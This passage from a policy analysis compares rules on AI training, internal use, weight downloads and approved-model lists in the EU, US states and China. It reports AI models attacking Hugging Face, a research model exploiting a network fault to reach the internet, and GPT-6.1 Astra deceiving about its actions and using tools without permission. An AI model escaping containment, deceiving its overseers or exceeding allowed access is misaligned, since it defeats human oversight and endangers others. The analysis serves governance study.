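The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers may sign to show they comply with the act, extends further back into development. Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before a model is on the market. They must reassess these risks when a model gets more training, more computing power at the time of use, or new tools.

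The developer largely decides how the rules apply in practice. It defines its own risk tiers and updates its detailed report on a model only when it has reason to think a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could judge each of many small changes to be immaterial, even if together they made the model much more capable. They are most concerned about internal models, which can change daily.

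Under the Code, officials also learn less about models that developers use only internally. Developers must submit detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For an internal model, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

The Commission's powers to intervene are also strongest at the point of sale. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to take measures to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. Such measures might affect later training of the same model, but the act contains no express power to halt a training run.

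### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but unlike the EU act, they also explicitly mention internal use. A large developer must send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Its safety framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and must also cover the risk that a model in internal use escapes human oversight.

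Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper list several possible meanings, including how long staff use the model, how much they use it and how far they rely on its output. A developer could reasonably claim to still be trying out a model that already writes much of the developer's research code.

The quarterly summaries also leave long intervals in which a model can change. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, trains further every day in February, and may find substantially more capable by March. The company sets its own criteria for which changes it must disclose, and the next summary need not include the underlying test results. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check what the company tells them.

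Incident reports may reach the states faster. New York will require them within 72 hours, and California requires them within 15 days. The limit in both states is 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. California also protects some safety staff who report dangers. Officials can learn through these provisions that something has gone wrong during internal use or testing, but they learn little about a training run that appears to be going well.

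OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU act, seems to describe the company's duties for internal models more narrowly than SB 53 does. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", with the internal cases limited to risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and gives circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI may deal with the other internal risks under its separate safety rules.

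The RAISE Act applies earliest of these laws, because it requires a large developer to file an ownership statement before it starts developing a frontier model in New York. The Act therefore reaches training, but only as a registration requirement. The statement does not list the models the company is building, and once the company has filed, it can train any model. The Act covers only models with some connection to New York.

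### A lawsuit over how OpenAI tests its models

A court could impose limits on AI development before release that these statutes do not. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor the testing of its models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI had released the models, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

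Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could set conditions for testing and perhaps for training. OpenAI says it has worked openly to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a difficulty every major AI developer has found.

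The case also shows that a nuisance claim is a way to respond to training that has already caused trouble, but a poor way to check a new run beforehand. Bonta sued four months after the attack, over one of what he says are 80 known incidents, and he complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, "irrespective of deployment plans". The rule therefore applies even if OpenAI keeps the model private.

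In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra jobs also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

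The September pause began after a research model used a fault in the network's settings to reach the internet, and lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since trained its frontier models without a live internet connection.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though they covered different sets of models. The government's action in June kept Fable 5 off sale for 19 days, while Anthropic went on training. The effects differed because OpenAI was responding to evidence about its training systems and the models in them, while the government was responding to access to a finished product.

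OpenAI has since made it easier to stop work in progress. Its Control Room system gives each research job an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output. After an order to stop, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models are blocked until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Blocking output works well for stopping reinforcement learning, in which a model must keep producing attempts at its tasks, but it would do less to stop pretraining, in which the model mostly processes existing text.

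### Safety cases for training

OpenAI also requires written arguments for some of this work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

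To argue that a training run is safe, a developer has to show that it will notice dangerous behaviour, contain it and stop the run in time. This differs from the argument for deployment, where the developer can test the finished model and describe how customers will use it, because nobody knows before or during training what the model will be able to do.

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

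Safety cases add to the reviews that OpenAI requires before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. Later it relies more on the model's alignment.

OpenAI makes all of these decisions itself. A staff group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI could relax the rules without anyone else's approval. The two pauses show that it has been willing to accept real delays under the rules, but both followed security failures. They are weaker evidence of what the company would do if a training run looked only moderately risky and a competitor was close to a launch.

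Some outsiders can now see part of OpenAI's training. In November the company signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These firms can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

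The agreements have limits. Apollo Research's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also needs the company's formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish what employees say. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The published terms give no evaluator the power to stop a training run.

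### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic postponed training without being prompted by an incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and improve alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he described this as holding the company to a higher standard and said it would extend the delay if safety progress was not good enough by January.

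Amodei called six weeks substantial, because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier example, where each company gains 15 points a year, losing six weeks of progress would reduce the leader's 7.5-point lead by about 1.7 points. Anthropic would probably lose less, because it can continue reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained, and its staff can use those models to prepare the postponed run.

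The delay applies to the most expensive stage of training, which no release rule in the United States has affected. But Anthropic set the date itself and will judge whether its progress is sufficient. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training run would have begun in November without the announcement.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify, because it began as a decision about release and ended in a change to training. In September the company cancelled the model's planned launch after internal tests. According to Wall Street Journal passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was more deceptive about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission,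 sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI kept the base model and hopes to use it for further reinforcement learning and for later members of the GPT-6 family. It also described GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case from the models it had paused after the September escape.

The refusal therefore affected the stages of training differently. It did not affect pretraining, since OpenAI kept the result of that work. It made some post-training less valuable, because the company could not sell what that work had produced, and it gave staff a strong reason to train the next version differently. In this case, the release check's indirect influence on training was useful. People who want less deceptive products should count the decision as a success, but those who want the best internal model to improve more slowly have little reason to, because OpenAI could continue developing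 it without the launch.

A government veto over release would probably have had the same effect. OpenAI would still have had the base model, and a law limited to releases would have given officials no say in the next training run. A rule could require a new review of every model trained from the same base, but that review would also come after training. What OpenAI may do next with this base model depends on its safety cases for training, which would have applied even if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra.

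The evidence about motives is also mixed. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Even a company with no safety policy might shelve a product that ignores its customers' instructions.

### The costs of rules at the training stage

Both companies now want common rules that go further than the current ones. Amodei has called for legislation "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to exceed a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits and what part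 governments would play.

Any such rule needs a way to predict how capable a model will be. Officials can know how much computing power a planned training run will use, but this is a crude guide, because better methods and post-training can make a model much more capable with the same computing power. OpenAI prefers to combine perplexity with other tests. But perplexity also misses gains from post-training and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

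Astra and its successor show how much a forecast can miss. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August, less than a month before the launch, that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. GPT-6.1 Astra then turned out to be less well aligned than the model before it, which no measure of computing power would have predicted. These cases are a good argument against relying on a single decision before pretraining, but a much weaker one against repeated checks during training, when staff can test the model itself.

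Those checks are expensive. OpenAI reported that tightening security in August required substantial engineering work, brought significant costs and delayed its research. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A large developer can absorb the expense and delays more easily than a small one.

Checks by outsiders are also intrusive. An inspector checking whether a run has passed a limit needs to see checkpoints, training data or the code that produces the measurements. These are a company's most valuable secrets, and each person given access increases the risk of theft. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see live monitoring data. The comparison shows that governments can closely supervise private companies. But a nuclear plant is large and stays in one place, whereas an AI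 developer can run several experiments on the same computers and copy a model to train it in different ways.

Developers might also escape a training rule by moving their training abroad, if they can rent enough computing power there and send back the finished weights. A sales rule is harder to escape, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever it trains. Moving a frontier run would be slow and expensive, since it needs a huge data centre, a lot of electricity and many scarce chips. The risk is greater for New York than for the United States as a whole, because developers in New York need only cross a state border.

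The argument against acting alone applies to training rules too. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. OpenAI complains that it had to pause without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. The difficulty is real, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in rules that bind their rivals. If every US company delayed by six weeks and Chinese developers did not slow down, the US companies would stay in the same order but lose an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

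The table sets each rule against the four stages it might affect.

| Rule | Pretraining | Post-training | Internal use | Sale or outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | No limit | No limit | Reported limits on employees for 30 days, if the developer takes part | Voluntary review before release to partners |
| Commerce Department letter of June 2026 | No limit | No general limit | Foreign employees barred from two models for two weeks | Foreign nationals barred without a licence |
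| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notification at the compute threshold; no need to wait | Risk assessment under the Code for models within the act | Covered on Apollo Research's reading, but disputed | Full duties; the Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| SB 53 | No limit | No limit | Review of risks before "extensive" use; quarterly summaries | Report on each new model |
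| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Ownership statement before development | Covered by the same statement | Much the same as SB 53 | Report on each new model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, data and weights on request | Code, data and weights on request | Code, data and weights on request; no ban on use | Ban for developers that do not take part |
| OpenAI's own rules | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Safety cases and monitoring; two pauses in 2026 | Safety review first | Safety review first; GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
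| Anthropic's delay of November 2026 | Start moved from November to January or later | No limit announced | No limit announced | No limit announced |

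## Download gates and approved-model lists

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train the model further. A download gate is any rule or decision that keeps people from obtaining a model's weights. An approved-model list controls which models people may offer, host, buy or run, however they obtained them.

### What a downloader can do

According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, withdrawing published weights would have no practical effect because copies would still be online. A developer also cannot limit how people use a model on their own servers.

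Training an existing model further costs far less than training a new one from scratch. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, processed 14.8 trillion tokens and cost about $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research. Olmo 3's developers trained it on 20 billion more tokens in a later stage. At V3's cost per token, that would cost about $7,500, or roughly 0.14% of the cost of the V3 run. Reinforcement learning can cost much more because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

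Many developers now start from someone else's weights. Roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the National Law Review. Models built on Qwen include K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, and SEA-LION, Singapore's main national model. Both are partly attempts to depend less on foreign AI companies.

The largest open models are harder to adapt. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. That is too much for a home computer, but not for a company that rents a few dozen AI chips.

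### The developer and the hosting site

The developer's decision not to publish a model is the only control that affects every outsider at once. By April 2026 Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons. Other companies could no longer build on its newest work, though they still had the older Qwen models. Alibaba's engineers had the new weights and could keep training them. The company lost only what outsiders might have contributed, such as bug reports and published improvements.

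Keeping weights private does not prevent theft or stop another developer from publishing an equally capable model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos is effective only until open models, which are roughly four to eight months behind, catch up.

Most people download weights from a few websites, chiefly Hugging Face and GitHub, so a government could order those sites to remove a model. Italy's ban on DeepSeek's app in January 2025 shows why it might want to. The ban could work on the app because DeepSeek supplied the service, but it had no effect on copies of the weights that other people controlled, and these remained freely available, including on Hugging Face.

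The EU AI Act formally covers such models. Open-source models lose their partial exemption once they are classified as having systemic risk, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a general-purpose model. CEPS points out that a representative cannot control copies that strangers pass on. It proposes placing legal duties on hosting platforms in Europe and enabling the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to test models' offensive cyber abilities without relying on developers' reports.

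Duties for hosts would probably deter most companies from using a banned model, since they have little reason to risk a fine for a file they could replace with another model. The duties would not stop someone who already had a copy or was willing to use a file-sharing network. A host would also have to recognise a banned model after someone had renamed it or trained it a little further. And if officials began testing a model only after it appeared on the site, thousands of people could download it before the tests were finished. A waiting period before hosts published very capable models would prevent this, but developers could publish elsewhere first.

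### Export controls on weights

The United States has had an export rule for model weights since January 2025, but does not enforce it. The rule, numbered 4E091, requires a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, and officials would normally refuse a licence for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covers weights trained in other countries in facilities built around American AI chips.

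The rule exempts published weights and models that others make from them with limited further training. It also exempts closed models weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to divert them. Its coverage therefore shrinks as open models improve.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule, but it never removed the text from the regulations. The National Law Review notes that the department could revive it without notice or public comment. In July 2026 the department still planned to replace the rule by the end of September.

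China is considering its own controls, even though its developers publish most of the leading open models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights, key checkpoints, source code and training methods of large models that meet any of three criteria. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the rules would apply.

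| Criterion in the draft | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| "Global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top 10 on a public evaluation | Hard to count, because the draft names no ranking body and accepts many kinds of ranking |

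The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk expects it to encourage companies to rush out large models before the rule is final. A restriction meant to slow the spread of weights could therefore speed up publication for a few months. Governments could reduce this effect by announcing and applying such a rule on the same day. Companies could also avoid the rule by designing models with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

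The ministries did apply one part at once, the requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released. So far, registration has been more a source of information for officials than a barrier. The Commerce Ministry also promised simpler procedures for open-source exports.

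*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use the restricted models through an API, website or app. They could build products on the models and perhaps copy the models' answers, but could not train the weights. The consultation ended on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted the rule.

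Neither country's export rule stops a developer from training a model at home. Either could hinder a company that trains abroad, because moving a checkpoint to a foreign data centre can be an export. The Chinese ministry has promised to simplify licensing for companies' own computing centres overseas, which would remove much of that obstacle.

### The user's own machine

China has begun to regulate models that run on phones. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, requires users to activate such a service through official channels. The phone must review the model's output, keep safety logs, and receive new lists of forbidden keywords when it is online. The company that offers the service is responsible for meeting these requirements, so a person who downloads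 weights and runs them with other software avoids all of them.

Governments can also attach conditions to chip exports, as the US did in January 2026. Its rule makes exports of Nvidia H200-class chips to China depend partly on cloud companies promising not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips. If the companies keep their promises, this could stop some weights from leaving a data centre, but it does not restrict which models the companies train or run.

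None of these controls takes the weights away from the company that made them.

| Where the control applies | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's decision to publish | Everyone outside the company | The developer, thieves, and users of a similar open model |
| Hosting site | Casual users and companies that obey the law | The developer, people who have copies, and users of other sites |
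| Export law | Companies that want to send or publish weights abroad | The developer at home, and anyone using weights already public |
| User's machine | Customers of a device or cloud service with built-in checks | The developer, and anyone with unrestricted hardware |

### Approved-model lists

An approved-model list excludes every model not on it. The annex naming the US organisations that could use Mythos 5 is instead an approved-customer list, which controls who may use one restricted model. A country could have both, allowing a model to be sold, but only to certain buyers.

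Governments can also limit which models they buy. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court blocked parts of this a month later. The order excluded one supplier, so it was closer to a blacklist than to an approved list. A government can also judge a model by whose weights it started from. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver from its national model programme for relying on pretrained components that were not independent. In both cases, other buyers could still use the excluded company's models.

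### China's register of public services

The largest working example of an approved-model list is China's register of generative AI services. Its legal basis is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover most well-known chatbots.

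A provider first tests its own model. Under China's national standard, in force since November 2025, at least 90% of the sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard suggests testing with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The last group includes questions about the country's political system, ethnic groups and history, so that a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive subject.

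The provider then files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must also file its algorithm separately with the central office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The average filing in Beijing now takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). An app that calls a model already on the register needs only a simpler local registration, but it must show users the model's name and number.

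China's register of generative AI services grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, plus 955 registered apps and functions (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). These figures are not counts of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). In the related algorithm registry, for example, Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for consumers and once for businesses (ChinaTalk, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*).

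Registration affects training more than most Western release rules do. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and filter what they collect. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not train on that source. A company that hopes to launch a public service therefore has to prepare for its filing long before the model is finished.

But the 31 risks concern what a model writes: subversive or obscene content, discrimination, breaches of copyright and privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. None of the tests measures how well a model can attack a computer network or do AI research. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears (2026) expects Beijing to add such tests to the existing filing when it needs them. That would be quicker than creating a new system, though the regulator would need quite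 different expertise.

Officials can order a provider to correct a breach, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The figure does not show how many were missing from the register, but it suggests that many products reach the public without meeting all the requirements.

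### Retrained models, private models and old downloads

A developer can retrain a listed model after approval. The Chinese measures provide for changes to a filing, but the national standard calls only for providers to have a process for repeating their own assessment after "important" updates. In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded a change to only one filing, though some companies may have made new filings for updated models instead. Developers revise their models so often that most retraining probably never appears on the register.

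Other companies that retrain a listed model seem to face a stricter rule. The consultancy AppInChina advises in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that an app is much more likely to need a full filing if its maker has changed the model's weights. This advice is not official, and local offices may differ.

A regulator could detect retraining by recording a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the approved weights. Any further training would change the code, whether it added a dangerous ability or made a minor correction, so officials would still have to test the model to tell which had happened. They would also need access to the weights actually running on the company's servers.

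The Chinese rules are clearer than the EU AI Act about a model that never leaves its developer. Their Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Because the exemption covers use as well as research, a Chinese company could use an unregistered model to write code for the model's successor indefinitely. The register fails the first test of reach applied earlier to Western rules, because companies have to register only when they offer a service to the public.

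A list could cover this case only if it controlled what computers run as well as what companies offer. But even if every data centre or AI chip could run only listed models, a model in training would never match an approved one, because training changes the weights at every step. The system would have to block all training or make an exception for it. An exception would need a separate process for approving each training run, and the list of finished models would add nothing to that process.

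The third difficulty is models that have already been downloaded. Article 20 allows Chinese authorities to block foreign services that break the rules, but blocking a website doesn't stop someone from using a file already on their computer. A company that used the file to run a public service in China would probably need its own full filing, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. The register could therefore keep a banned foreign model out of legal public products. But a company that ran the same model privately, or trained it further for its own research, would fall under the Article 2 exemption.

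Approved-model lists are reasonably good at controlling what the public is offered, provided officials check for updates. They have little effect on private development, and a determined user with an old copy can ignore them.

### The US exemption for open models

The White House's August 2026 framework exempts open models from its voluntary 30-day review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, says the exemption covers models from US companies. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the industry Chinese models were exempt too. Both could be right if the framework's text exempts every open model, but outsiders cannot check until it is published.

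Supporters of the exemption want American open models to flourish. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said they have a "tremendous role", and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models improve security as well as development, though his company also sells the chips that run them. Banks and other regulated businesses like that they can adapt an open model and keep it on their own machines. Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told CNN that companies can use open models to build their own cyber defences (*Open vs. closed*, 2026).

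Competition with China strengthens this argument. Chinese companies already lead in open models, and the US government could not easily make them wait for permission to publish. A review that delayed only American models would give customers another reason to choose Chinese ones.

Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both closed and open models. His company sells closed models and would benefit if open competitors faced more rules, but the objection to exempting open models does not depend on his motives. An attacker who cannot get a restricted ability from a closed model may get it a few months later from an open one, without an account that anyone can suspend. Kimi K3's one success in the simulated network attack is early evidence of this.

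The exemption changes less in practice than either side suggests. The review is voluntary, so developers of closed models can also decline it, and Chinese developers would have been unlikely to volunteer. US officials can still test Chinese models after publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and warn defenders about what they find.

The exemption matters most for powerful open models made in the United States. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it after launch, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A short voluntary review of only the most capable open models would do little to weaken American developers' position against China. The administration may reconsider, because CNN's sources described open models as excluded "at least for now" and some officials in Washington have considered restricting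 them.
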